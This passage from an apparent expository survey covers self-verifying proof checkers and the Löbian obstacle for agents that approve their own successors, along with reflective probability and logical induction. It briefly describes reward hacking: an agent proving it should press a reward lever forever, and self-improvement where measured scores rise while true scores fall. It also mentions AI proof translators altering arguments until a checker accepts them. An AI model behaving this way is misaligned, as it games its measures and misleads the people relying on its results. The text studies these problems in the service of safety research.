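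### If con-leche checks its own proof

Con-leche's guarantee depends on a proof that the official kernel accepted, and bugs in that kernel were the reason for writing con-leche. If the proof relied on an undiscovered kernel bug, con-leche might be faulty. Other checkers can reduce this risk by checking the same proof. Lean's *Checker "kiota"* reports that a kernel written from scratch in Rust accepts a test file named con-leche in under three minutes. The file apparently contains con-leche's own code and proofs.

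Con-leche could also check the proof. Its acceptance would be some evidence that the official kernel made no mistake, because a proof that exploits a bug in one program will probably fail in a program without that bug. It would be very little evidence that con-leche itself is reliable, because a con-leche that wrongly accepts some proofs might accept an incorrect proof of its own consistency. A rejection would be more informative, since at least one of the two checkers would have to be wrong.

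Gödel's theorem does not rule out this self-check, because con-leche would accept only the conditional statement A → ¬□False. But by Löb's theorem, Lean can prove "if con-leche accepts a proof of P, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove. Adding A as an axiom would give Lean this implication for every P that makes a checkable claim about all numbers, but the result would be a stronger theory, as in the progressions described earlier.

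### Earlier verified checkers

In 2006 John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines of code. Working in HOL Light itself, he proved the consistency of its logic minus the axiom that an infinite set exists. To prove the full logic consistent, he had to add an axiom that provides a much larger collection of sets. In both cases the theory he worked in was stronger than the one he proved consistent. His model was detailed but left out the rules for introducing new definitions.

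Kumar and colleagues added these rules in the HOL in HOL project. They made the existence of a suitable set theory an explicit hypothesis of their theorem rather than adding an axiom, and they also produced a verified implementation. Benja Fallenstein and Kumar later used HOL in HOL to study how one reasoning system can trust another. The project also led to Candle, a verified version of HOL Light, which Machine Logic recommends to anyone whose main concern is soundness.

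Jared Davis's Milawa, completed in 2009, needs no such assumption because it proves something weaker. A simple checker verifies a more powerful one, which then verifies the next, and so on. Each step proves that any statement the new checker accepts as proved also has a proof that the original checker would accept. This does not imply that the original checker's logic is consistent, so Gödel's theorem does not rule it out. Davis and Magnus Myreen later used a different proof assistant, HOL4, to prove that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it.

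MetaCoq is a project to verify a checker for the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, in Coq itself. It assumes as an axiom that Coq's type theory is *normalising*, meaning that simplifying a well-typed expression always ends. The checker needs this property because it simplifies expressions to compare them. Normalisation also implies consistency, so if Coq is consistent, it can't prove this axiom.

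### How lean4lean differs

Lean4lean's design is close to MetaCoq's. Carneiro (2024) presents it in *Lean4Lean* as the first complete checker for the current version of Lean other than the official kernel. It could check all of Mathlib and ran 20 to 50 per cent slower than the official kernel. Carneiro plans to formalise the rules of Lean's type theory, prove that the program follows them, and prove the theory consistent.

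This requires facts about the rules themselves. One is *unique typing*, the property that if an expression has two types, those types are equal under Lean's rules. Carneiro thought he had proved this in 2019 but later found an error. In 2024 unique typing was again a conjecture, although his model of Lean in set theory did not depend on it. Con-leche's proof relates the program's results directly to sets, so it doesn't need the theory of the rules to be completed first.

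In August 2026 lean4lean's consistency proof did not yet cover inductive types, the kind of data type in which the Collatz bug occurred. De Moura writes that finishing that part would have revealed the bug. In October he expected the verification to take a few more months. In December Breitner mentioned rumours that AI had completed the theoretical part, but nobody had published it.

lean4lean is less useful than nanoda as a second opinion, because it is derived from the official kernel and, as Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* acknowledges, probably shares some of its bugs. The same similarity makes verifying it worthwhile. A completed proof would show that the methods used in the official kernel are sound, and any bug that the two programs share would prevent the proof from going through. Con-leche's proof gives no such information about the official kernel.

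### From a checked statement to what people take it to say

None of these checkers can verify that a formal statement means what its readers think it means. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* says that Lean can establish that a statement has been proved but "not whether it is the intended statement".

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean as "for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ". This is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean will still accept it as a well-formed statement. The mistake would come to light when no one could find a proof. If a mistake instead makes a statement too weak, the statement may have an easy proof that doesn't establish the theorem readers care about.

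Longer statements are harder to inspect. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the relevant definitions carefully. It describes the existence of the proof as by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

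Sometimes the Lean code released with a paper leaves out the paper's main result altogether. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for around 38 of these does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have been misled.

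Even if the formal statement is correct, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) examine the use of AI to translate written proofs into Lean. The AI system may change the argument until Lean accepts it, so the formal proof can be valid even if the original has a gap. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to its written proof. The theorem still holds if the formal statement is right, but the Lean check gives no assurance about the written argument.

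The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case because its statement takes only two lines and was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because Lean has to assign the zeta function a value there, although the function has none in ordinary mathematics. Two independent tools, one of them part of con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's library proves exactly this statement.

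Con-leche's own theorem is also a formal statement. It depends on definitions of when the program accepts an environment and when a collection of sets is a model of an environment. People have to read those definitions to know that the theorem rules out a proof of False, and having con-leche check the theorem again would not replace that reading.

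## An agent that must prove its successor safe

A proof checker like con-leche only accepts or rejects proofs. An agent also acts on what it has proved, and it may rewrite its own code or build another agent. An agent that acts only on proofs would first need to prove that this *successor* is safe. If the successor reasons in the same theory as the agent, Löb's theorem blocks the obvious proof. Researchers call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

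### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. One part of the program is an ordinary problem solver, which interacts with the environment and collects rewards. Alongside it runs a proof searcher, which looks for a new program together with a proof of the following *target theorem*:

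utility of switching to the new program at time t > utility of carrying on without it

If the searcher finds such a proof before time t, the machine switches to the new program, which may overwrite everything, including the searcher. "Carrying on" includes searching for something better, so the theorem also implies that switching now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the machine's axioms and its utility function. The machine may replace its utility function, but only if the change is better as measured by the present one.

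The searcher has to start from axioms that describe how each instruction changes the machine's memory and that include the machine's initial code, which contains the searcher itself. A program can contain a full description of its own text, so this isn't circular. Other axioms cover rewards, possible environments, arithmetic and probability. The machine can also turn an observation of its own memory into a theorem, such as "at time 7,775,555, bits 6 to 9 were 1001", after checking that reading those bits would not change them.

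Schmidhuber's optimality theorem also assumes that the axioms are consistent. If they are, Gödel's second theorem implies that the machine can't prove their consistency. Consistency is also too weak an assumption in general. Suppose the axioms wrongly describe a lever as giving a reward each time the machine presses it. They may still be consistent, and the machine could prove that it should turn itself into a program that presses the lever forever. The optimality theorem's conclusion is reliable only if the target theorems the machine proves are true.

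A second difficulty concerns later rewrites. Schmidhuber answers the worry that one of them might be destructive by saying that the machine makes the first rewrite only if it is provably useful with all later ones taken into account. But the machine hasn't found the later rewrites yet. It can assume only that the searcher will have proved a target theorem for each of them. To count them as improvements, it needs the implication "if this target theorem is provable, then it is true", which is a reflection statement.

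Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove the value of doubling the speed of one of the searcher's subroutines. But finding rewrites sooner helps only if the rewrites are good, so even this proof seems to need reflection unless the task provides another way to prove the speedup is useful. Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove.

### The obstacle, step by step

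*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) isolated the problem in a simpler model. Its "tiling" agents approve the construction of very similar agents, which do the same in turn, like a pattern of tiles repeating across a floor.

Let Safe(b) mean "if action b is carried out, then the goal is achieved or nothing important changes". The parent agent takes an action b only if it has proved Safe(b) in a theory T. It is deciding whether to build a successor with the same goal, theory and rule, and it can read the successor's code. It would like to reason as follows.

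1. If the successor takes an action b, it has found a proof of Safe(b) in T, because its code requires one.
2. So if the successor takes b, then □Safe(b).
3. □Safe(b) → Safe(b).
4. So if the successor takes b, then Safe(b).
5. This holds for every b, and a successor that does nothing changes nothing important. Building the successor is therefore safe.

T can prove lines 1 and 2. Line 3 is a reflection statement, so by Löb's theorem T proves it only if T already proves Safe(b). But the argument needs line 3 for every action open to the successor, including dangerous ones. If T proves that an action b is unsafe, line 3 for b implies that T does not prove Safe(b), and therefore that T is consistent. T cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

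The parent could manage without line 3 if it predicted each of the successor's actions and proved it safe. But a parent that can do this has little use for a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore want the parent to rely on general facts about how the successor chooses, without predicting its choices. They call this the Vingean principle, after the writer Vernor Vinge.

The agent cannot approve even a copy of itself, which would act on the same proofs as it does. This obstacle is more serious than the familiar fact that some safe programs cannot be proved safe, because an agent could do without a few of those programs.

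### A machine and its assistant

The problem can arise without self-modification. Weaver imagines a machine that is allowed to perform an action once it has verified a sentence A. To save work, it builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and alerts it after proving A. The alert lets the machine conclude □A, but it needs A itself before it can act. It therefore has to fetch the proof and check every line, even though it can already conclude that the check will succeed. If the proof is too long to check, the machine can't act.

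We could change the permission to let the machine act on □A as well as on A, and it could then act on the alert. But Weaver points out that the machine might prove "A or □A" without proving either half. It still couldn't act, even though either half would permit the action. The machine also couldn't act if the permission required "for every n, A(n)" and it proved only that each A(n) is provable.

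The machine also cannot delete the boxes from its theorems. PA proves □Con(PA) → □⊥, but deleting the boxes gives Con(PA) → ⊥, which is false if PA is consistent. Weaver's own solution is the assertibility predicate described earlier.

The wider permission also has to cover successors. If the successor may act on "provable", the parent has to accept "provably provable", and so on. A single condition Q(b) might seem to cover all these levels. Using the diagonal lemma, we can choose it so that

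T ⊢ Q(b) ↔ (Safe(b) ∨ □Q(b))

Suppose the parent and successor both act on proofs of Q(b). The equivalence gives T ⊢ □Q(b) → Q(b), which is the kind of statement the parent was missing. But by Löb's theorem, T then proves Q(b) for every b, so an agent with this rule would approve every action, safe or not.

### Running out of levels

The simplest way around the obstacle is to give the successor a weaker theory. In the progression described earlier, R(0) is PA, and each later theory adds reflection for the one before it. Suppose the first agent acts on proofs in R(3).

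| Generation | Acts on proofs in | Strongest theory it can approve for a successor |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | R(3) | R(2) |
| First successor | R(2) | R(1) |
| Second successor | R(1) | R(0), which is PA |
| Third successor | R(0) | None of these theories |

An agent that starts with R(n) therefore gets n generations of successors. If it started with R(1,000) and each generation lasted a day, the line would end in less than three years. The last agent could still approve a successor that used only a finite part of PA, since PA proves reflection for each of its finite parts, but that successor would be weaker still.

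The line still ends if the first agent starts from R(ω), the union of all these theories. That agent would have to pick a particular R(n) for its successor, and if n were a million, a million generations would remain. Higher ordinals allow longer lines with less of their length fixed in advance, but every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, so an agent trying to improve itself would have to become worse at mathematics at every step. If each level adds uniform reflection, an R(1) agent can use induction up to ε₀. It can therefore prove that the player always wins the hydra game, in which the player cuts heads off a tree that grows new branches after each cut. Its PA successor can't prove this.

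### An endless sequence of theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff looked for ways to continue the line of successors without weakening the theory at each step. One of their constructions uses an endless list of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …. Each contains a base theory T and reflection for the next theory on the list, so an agent using T₀ can approve a successor using T₁, which can approve one using T₂, and so on.

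The obvious version is inconsistent. The theories differ only in their position on the list, so T₀ proves that raising every index by one turns a proof in T₀ into a proof in T₁. For any sentence P that doesn't mention the indices, T₀ therefore proves □₀P → □₁P. T₀ also proves □₁P → P, which is reflection for T₁, so it proves □₀P → P. When P is ⊥, Löb's theorem implies that T₀ proves ⊥.

To prevent this, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attached a condition to each reflection axiom:

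ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁P → P)

Here ψ(n) is the sentence "n does not code a proof of ⊥ in ZF". If ZF is consistent, T can verify each particular ψ(n) by calculation, so every theory on the list still has reflection for the next. But T₀ can't prove that ψ(n) holds for all n, and without that it can't shift all its proofs up by one.

The proof that T₀ is consistent, with PA as the base theory, starts from the fact that a contradiction in T₀ would require a false reflection axiom, and hence a false theorem of T₁. That theorem would require a false reflection axiom of T₁, and so on without end. A reflection axiom can be false only if its ψ(n) is true. So if T₀ is inconsistent, ψ(n) is true for every n, which means that ZF is consistent.

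A modest extension of PA can carry out this reasoning. If T₀ were inconsistent, the extension would prove that inconsistency, and therefore that ZF is consistent. ZF proves everything the extension proves, so ZF would prove its own consistency. If ZF is consistent, this is impossible, so T₀ is consistent too.

The drawback is that T₀ proves a falsehood. It proves that if ψ(n) held for all n, its proofs could be shifted and it would be inconsistent. It therefore proves that ψ(n) fails for some n, which means that ZF is inconsistent. Like PA + ¬Con(PA), T₀ is consistent but not 1-consistent.

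This could matter in practice. An agent with the goal of making a computer eventually halt could prove that a search for a contradiction in ZF would succeed, then set the computer to run that search. The computer would run for ever. A fixed deadline for the goal would avoid this particular mistake, because a finite calculation could refute a false claim that the computer would halt in time.

### An unknown number of steps

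Their other construction, the parametric method, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a constant k to the language and gives no information about its value except that it is a natural number. The new reflection axioms, one for each formula P, are

k > 0 → (□P(k) → P(k − 1))

The box now means provability in the enlarged theory itself. If that theory could prove k > 0, it would be inconsistent by Löb's theorem, but it can't prove k > 0.

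If the base theory is sound, we can show by induction on k that the axioms are safe. When k is 0, the new axioms are trivially true. Suppose that all the axioms are true when k is 5. Then P(5) is true for any theorem P(k). This is exactly what the new axiom requires when k is 6, so the axioms are true for 6 as well. The same step works from any value of k to the next, so the axioms are true for every k.

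Now let k count time steps, and let each agent take an action only after proving that it is safe for k steps. Suppose k is 6 and the parent uses one step to build a successor. The successor will also act only on a proof that its action is safe for k steps. From such a proof the parent can infer safety for k − 1 = 5 steps. Adding the building step gives 6, so the parent can prove that building the successor is safe for k steps. The successor can use the same argument for its own successor.

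Because the axioms also hold when k is 0, the agent can never prove that its guarantee covers even one step. An outside observer can choose k as large as they like and see that the agent is safe for that many steps, but only by relying on the theory's soundness, which the agent can't prove. The agent's goal also doesn't determine the value of k, so it is hard to see why an agent would care about being safe for k steps.

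### Reflection in a proof assistant

Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, implemented a relative of the parametric method in the proof assistant HOL4. The idea came from a technical report by Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how agents can reason about their own future versions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this research took place, announced that report in *New report* (2015). According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the reason for the implementation was that few people had tried to model a verification system inside itself, and theory alone might give a poor idea of where the engineering difficulties lie. The most important difficulty came from HOL's type variables, which let one definition serve many types.

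Fallenstein and Kumar started from the HOL in HOL project. They call the logic in which they work outer HOL, and the copy of it that they describe and study inner HOL. For a given sentence P, their software proves in outer HOL that if inner HOL proves P, then P. The proof has two parts:

- The earlier project had shown that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL.
- The new software, about 1,800 lines of code and 1,000 lines of proof script, constructs a model in which the inner copy of P is true exactly when P itself is.

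The model requires a type as large as an inaccessible cardinal, and the theorem assumes that such a type exists. This assumption lets the software prove the reflection statement even for a false P without conflicting with Löb's theorem.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can install new versions of itself. If every new version must keep the old update mechanism, the system needs reflection only once. It checks that the text of the two mechanisms matches and requires a proof that the rest of the new version is safe. The obstacle appears when new versions may also change the update mechanism, because the system then has to trust versions that will trust further versions.

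A single large type isn't enough for this, since a proof in inner HOL can't use the assumption that outer HOL relies on. With n + 1 nested inaccessible cardinals, outer HOL can trust inner proofs that assume n of them. On its own, this would be another countdown, with each successor able to assume one fewer cardinal. To avoid this, Fallenstein and Kumar put the number of levels inside the statement the system has to prove.

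Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Let L(t) be the assumption that there are t nested inaccessibles. Each proposed version v must come with a proof of

for every t, L(t) → Safe(t, v)

Reflection turns this proof into a slightly weaker conclusion:

for every t, L(t + 1) → Safe(t, v)

Suppose we assume L(3) and want to show that the original system is safe for 3 updates. After the first update, the new version only has to be safe for the remaining 2, and L(3) guarantees that. Reflection requires one extra inaccessible, but this is balanced by having one fewer update left. The original system therefore meets the same condition it imposes on new versions, and those versions can reuse the argument, even with a different update mechanism.

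A guarantee for any number of updates requires accepting L(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that set theory with a Mahlo cardinal, a much larger kind of infinity, provides a model in which this is true. Someone who accepts the set theory behind con-leche already accepts L(t) for each particular t, so they have to assume only a little more. But the people who verify the system have to supply this assumption, and the system can't prove it. The operating system was also only an illustration. In 2015 MIRI named toy agents that reason this way inside HOL as the next goal.

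### Agents that compare expected outcomes

More recent work on tiling drops the requirement of proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study agents that maximize expected utility. Such an agent trusts its later self if it does not prefer to modify that self. Löb's theorem doesn't directly block this kind of trust, because the agent relies on probabilities rather than proofs.

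An ordinary agent may still want to rewrite itself. Suppose that someone who can predict the agent perfectly tosses a fair coin. On heads, they ask the agent for $10. On tails, they pay it $100 if it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying earns $45 on average. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses the agent $10, so an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse. Before the toss, it would therefore prefer to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. *Updateless decision theory* (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, removes this incentive because an agent that follows it already does what it would have wanted to commit to in advance, which here means paying.

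UDT 1.1, a version of updateless decision theory, picks a complete policy in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues prove that it never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume that the environment rewards only behaviour, and for any such policy there is another that behaves identically without self-modification, so the two are equally good. They find this result unsatisfying, since a single calculation settles every choice and the agent never has to trust a later decision.

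UDT 1.0 makes one choice at a time, which is more realistic but can leave its choices uncoordinated. Suppose an agent has to choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it will choose red this time too. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

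Demski and colleagues prove that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. They assume that such coordination problems don't occur, that each self-modification changes only one later response, and that the agent knows its later choices will follow UDT 1.0, along with some further assumptions. As the Vingean principle requires, the agent does not need to know what it will later choose.

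However, the agent must value its later choice at least as highly as if it already knew what that choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and they consider the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption by allowing an error of size ε. The agent may then prefer some self-modification, but by no more than ε. For the agent to become stable, the error must shrink towards zero across all possible modifications at once as the agent learns, and the result does not show that this will happen.

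These theorems give conditions under which an agent is stable, meaning that it sees no advantage in changing itself. An agent with a harmful goal could also meet these conditions.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a relative of Löb's theorem whose short proof uses only the first two derivability conditions. If T proves □(□P → P) → P, then T proves P.

1. P → (□P → P), by logic alone.
2. □P → □(□P → P), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
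3. □P → P, from line 2 and the assumption.
4. □(□P → P), from line 3 by condition 1.
5. P, from line 4 and the assumption.

Let P be "every program in this group cooperates", and let each program cooperate if it can find a proof of □P → P. If such a proof exists, they all cooperate, so the lemma's assumption holds and T proves P. As with FairBot, the programs make P true by acting on the proof, so the lemma doesn't help a parent that needs to know whether its successor's proofs about the outside world are correct.

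### Tests in place of proofs

Most practical systems that modify themselves, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their changes instead of proving them useful. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that no automatic gate that always either accepts or rejects a proposed change can accept all real improvements and nothing else. For any such gate, they construct a program that runs the gate on its own code, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it. The limit still holds if the gate can use randomness and err up to a third of the time.

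This argument is close to Rice's theorem, a general result about which properties of programs an algorithm can decide, and doesn't involve Löb's theorem. It doesn't affect the Gödel machine, which does not have to accept every improvement. A gate can also succeed if it only has to compare a finite list of proposals over a fixed number of steps, because it can run them all, but its guarantee then covers only performance within those limits. Moser and colleagues describe a chain of changes in which the measured score rises every time while the true score falls.

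### How much the obstacle matters

The obstacle affects what an agent does as well as what it can prove about itself. An agent that follows the proof rule will act on a proof it has found, yet it will refuse to build a copy of itself that would act on the same proof. This answers the objection that the agent merely can't prove its own sanity, which people can't do either, though they still make plans and delegate work. The refusal is a good reason to reject the rule as a design, but a much weaker reason to think that capable agents in general will have trouble with successors, because few people would insist on such a rule.

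Another suggestion is that an agent can trust its logic without proving it sound. Any agent that uses a logic L must already assume that what L proves is true. If this assumption stays outside L, Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it, and the agent can accept proofs in L from anyone.

Critics reply that the agent's decisions now depend on L′, which is L together with the belief that L is sound. The agent can trust a successor that relies only on L, but a successor like itself relies on L′, and the agent has no belief that L′ is sound. This is the step from R(0) to R(1) again. If the agent instead believes that L and this very belief are sound together, its theory is again T*, which is inconsistent.

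Defenders answer that the successor's beliefs don't matter as long as it produces valid proofs in L. This is true of Weaver's assistant, which only reports theorems, and of a successor that needs a proof in L for every decision. But a successor that approves further agents because it trusts L is making decisions that no proof in L supports. The defenders would have to describe a different rule for action to cover those decisions, and calling the trust "metalogical" doesn't provide one.

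A designer could also give the agent a rule that lets it build any successor that keeps the same theory and the same rule. The simpler version of Fallenstein and Kumar's operating system works this way. The designer has to trust the theory, but the agent only has to compare two pieces of code. No successor can then improve its logic or its way of approving changes. This restriction would be sensible for many systems, and it makes the obstacle matter much less in practice.

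Some supporters of the research defend formal proof because of the number of changes an agent might make. If each change had an independent one-in-a-million risk of a serious error, a billion changes would lead to about a thousand errors. To keep the total risk to 1 per cent, each change could carry a risk of only about one in a hundred billion, and human judgement is far less reliable than that. But proofs don't guarantee such a figure either, because one false axiom about the hardware or the environment could undermine all billion proofs. An agent could also lower the total risk by making far fewer changes.

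Ahrenbach argues that the Löbian obstacle makes most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy unsuitable for reflective agents, because those models use the standard logics of knowledge and belief. The objection applies only to models whose language allows sentences to refer to themselves.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the Löbian obstacle prevents a self-improving language model from fully certifying its successor, and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. This overstates what Löb's theorem rules out. An agent can certify a successor that uses a weaker theory, and engineers who accept a stronger theory can certify one that uses the agent's own. Approximate trust may still be the right approach for language models, but the reason would be that they don't normally choose their actions by proving them safe in a fixed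 theory, rather than the Löbian obstacle.

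## A reasoner that holds probabilities about its own future beliefs

The Löbian obstacle affects agents that act only on proof. People usually rely on something weaker than proof, the expectation that their later conclusions about a hard problem will be better than their present ones. A reasoner that assigns probabilities to sentences can trust itself in this way. It avoids some of the limits described so far by tolerating small errors about its own probabilities, but others return in a new form.

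### Probabilities that describe themselves

By Tarski's theorem, arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In 2013, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a language can still contain a symbol for the probabilities of its own sentences. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls this a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

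Let Pr be a function that assigns a probability to every sentence. Pr must be *coherent*, which means that we can spread a total weight of 1 over the models of the theory so that Pr(φ) is the combined weight of the models in which φ holds. Theorems then have probability 1, and sentences that the theory refutes have probability 0. The language also contains a symbol, written pr here, that should stand for Pr. Ideally the two would match exactly. As *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sets it out, this would mean that for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b

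a < Pr(φ) < b if and only if Pr(a < pr(φ) < b) = 1

No coherent function satisfies this. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G equivalent to pr(G) < 1, which means "G is less than certain".

1. Suppose that Pr(G) < 1. Then Pr(pr(G) < 1) = 1, reading the condition from left to right. Since G is equivalent to pr(G) < 1, it follows that Pr(G) = 1, which contradicts the supposition.
2. So Pr(G) = 1, and therefore Pr(pr(G) < 1) = 1. Reading the condition from right to left gives Pr(G) < 1, which is a contradiction.

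The *reflection principle* of the 2013 paper keeps only one direction:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr(a < pr(φ) < b) = 1

Step 1 still works, so the reasoner is certain of G (Pr(G) = 1), but step 2 does not. The reasoner is also certain that pr(G) is below 1 and above 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on. Any finite number of these statements are consistent with one another, so by the compactness theorem some model satisfies all of them. In that model, pr(G) is less than 1 by an infinitely small, nonstandard amount.

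*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post that presented the result, uses the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." Under the reflection principle, the statement's probability must be exactly 30 per cent. If it were higher, the reasoner would be certain that the statement is false, and if it were lower, certain that it is true. At 30 per cent, the reasoner is certain that the probability it assigns lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but can't tell whether that probability is below 0.3. It gives a 30 per cent chance to "just below" and a 70 per cent chance to "0.3 or just above", which is consistent with the statement's probability.

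One reader of the post asked whether a function could satisfy the principle trivially by assigning probability 1 to every statement about itself. Coherence prevents this, because pr(φ) cannot be both above and below the same number. The principle also implies a near-converse. If Pr assigns positive probability to a ≤ pr(φ) ≤ b, then a ≤ Pr(φ) ≤ b.

To show that such a function exists, the proof maps each coherent function to the set of coherent functions that describe its values correctly in this sense. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one function describes its own values correctly, but the proof gives no way to compute it.

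*How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts Saul Kripke's theory of truth. For some sentences, this approach gives only a range of probabilities, which can be the whole interval from 0 to 1.

### What the reflection principle leaves unsolved

A function can satisfy the reflection principle, but it can't assign probability 1 to the general statement that it does. Similarly, PA is consistent but can't prove its own consistency. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) derives a similar result from very weak assumptions about probability, one of which is that every theorem has probability 1. Suppose we add an axiom of exact introspection: if φ has probability 1, then so does "φ has probability 1". Let λ be a sentence equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1".

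1. If λ has probability 1, then so does "λ has probability 1", by the new axiom.
2. That sentence is equivalent to ¬λ, so λ and ¬λ both have probability 1, which is impossible.
3. The theory has therefore proved that λ does not have probability 1, which is equivalent to λ.
4. Since λ is a theorem, it has probability 1. This contradicts line 3.

The new axiom plays the part of the third derivability condition, □P → □□P.

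The reflection principle also does little to help an agent choose actions. A reply to the post describes an agent that can either take $5 or make a bet that pays $10 if a certain self-referential sentence is false and nothing if it is true. The sentence has probability 0.1, so the bet seems to be worth $9. But if the agent is certain that it will take the $5, the principle places no useful limit on the probability of the sentence *given that the agent bets*, because betting has probability 0. That conditional probability can be above one half, which makes the bet look worse than $5, so the agent takes the $5 as it expected to. The post itself says the Löbian obstacle remained unresolved.

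### A market in mathematical sentences

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) gave an algorithm that computes probabilities for all the sentences of a theory and improves them over time. They describe it as a market where, on day n, a share in a sentence φ costs Prₙ(φ) dollars. The share is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false. A *deductive process* outputs theorems as the days pass. On day n it might output every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters.

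A trader is a program that buys and sells shares each day according to the prices. It is *efficiently computable* if the time it takes to produce its strategy for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value a trader's holdings under every way of calling sentences true or false that the published theorems do not yet rule out. A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no efficiently computable trader exploits.

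If the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. Once the sentence was proved, every share would be worth $1, and the trader would gain 50 cents a day without further risk. A logical inductor must therefore correct this price. Traders don't need to know what a sentence means to exploit its price. For example, if φ and ¬¬φ have different prices, a trader can buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

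The traders' orders must change continuously with the prices. Otherwise, traders could buy a sentence equivalent to "my price today is below 50 cents" whenever its price was below 50 cents and sell it whenever it was not, and no price would balance their orders. If their orders shift continuously from buying to selling as the price rises, there is a price at which they do neither. The restriction serves the same purpose as the small error in the reflection principle. For a series of sentences of the form "my price on day n is below 80 cents", the price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 80 cents.

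The algorithm lists all efficiently computable traders, gives each a range of budgets, and combines them into one trader, giving less weight to those further down the list. Each day the algorithm sets prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices always converge and that the limiting prices, written Pr∞, are coherent probabilities.

The prices can also become accurate long before the proofs are published. Imagine a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although PA can't prove this in general. PA can still prove it for each particular input n by tracing the program's run, even if that takes far more than n days. Even so, the price on day n of "the output for n is 0, 1 or 2" tends to $1 as n grows. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy an underpriced share, wait for the proof and take the profit. The same holds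 for any series of theorems that a program can write down quickly, however long their proofs are.

### Trust in later prices

Let f(n) be some day after day n, and let Eₙ be the expected value according to the prices on day n. For any sequence of sentences φₙ that a program can write down quickly, the difference between Prₙ(φₙ) and Eₙ(Pr_f(n)(φₙ)) tends to 0. So in the limit, the inductor does not expect its probability for φₙ to rise or fall on average.

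*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of logical induction, points out that a reasoner could meet this condition and still not trust its later beliefs. Suppose it gives φ a probability of 0.5 and expects to become certain later, with equal chances, either that φ is true or that φ is false. Its expected later probability is also 0.5, yet it might think that whichever answer it settles on will be wrong.

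The *self-trust theorem* rules this out in the long run. Let pₙ be a probability that a program can quickly work out from the prices up to day n. Then

Eₙ[1(φₙ) · Ind(Pr_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)] ≳ pₙ · Eₙ[Ind(Pr_f(n)(φₙ) > pₙ)]

Here 1(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if it is false. Ind is a gradual version of "yes or no". It is 0 if the later probability is at most pₙ, rises steadily just above pₙ, and is 1 from pₙ + δₙ upward, where δₙ is a small positive number. The sign ≳ means that the left side may be smaller than the right, but only by an amount that tends to 0 as n grows. If we ignore these details and divide by the second expectation, we get roughly

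E_now(φ, given that Pr_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

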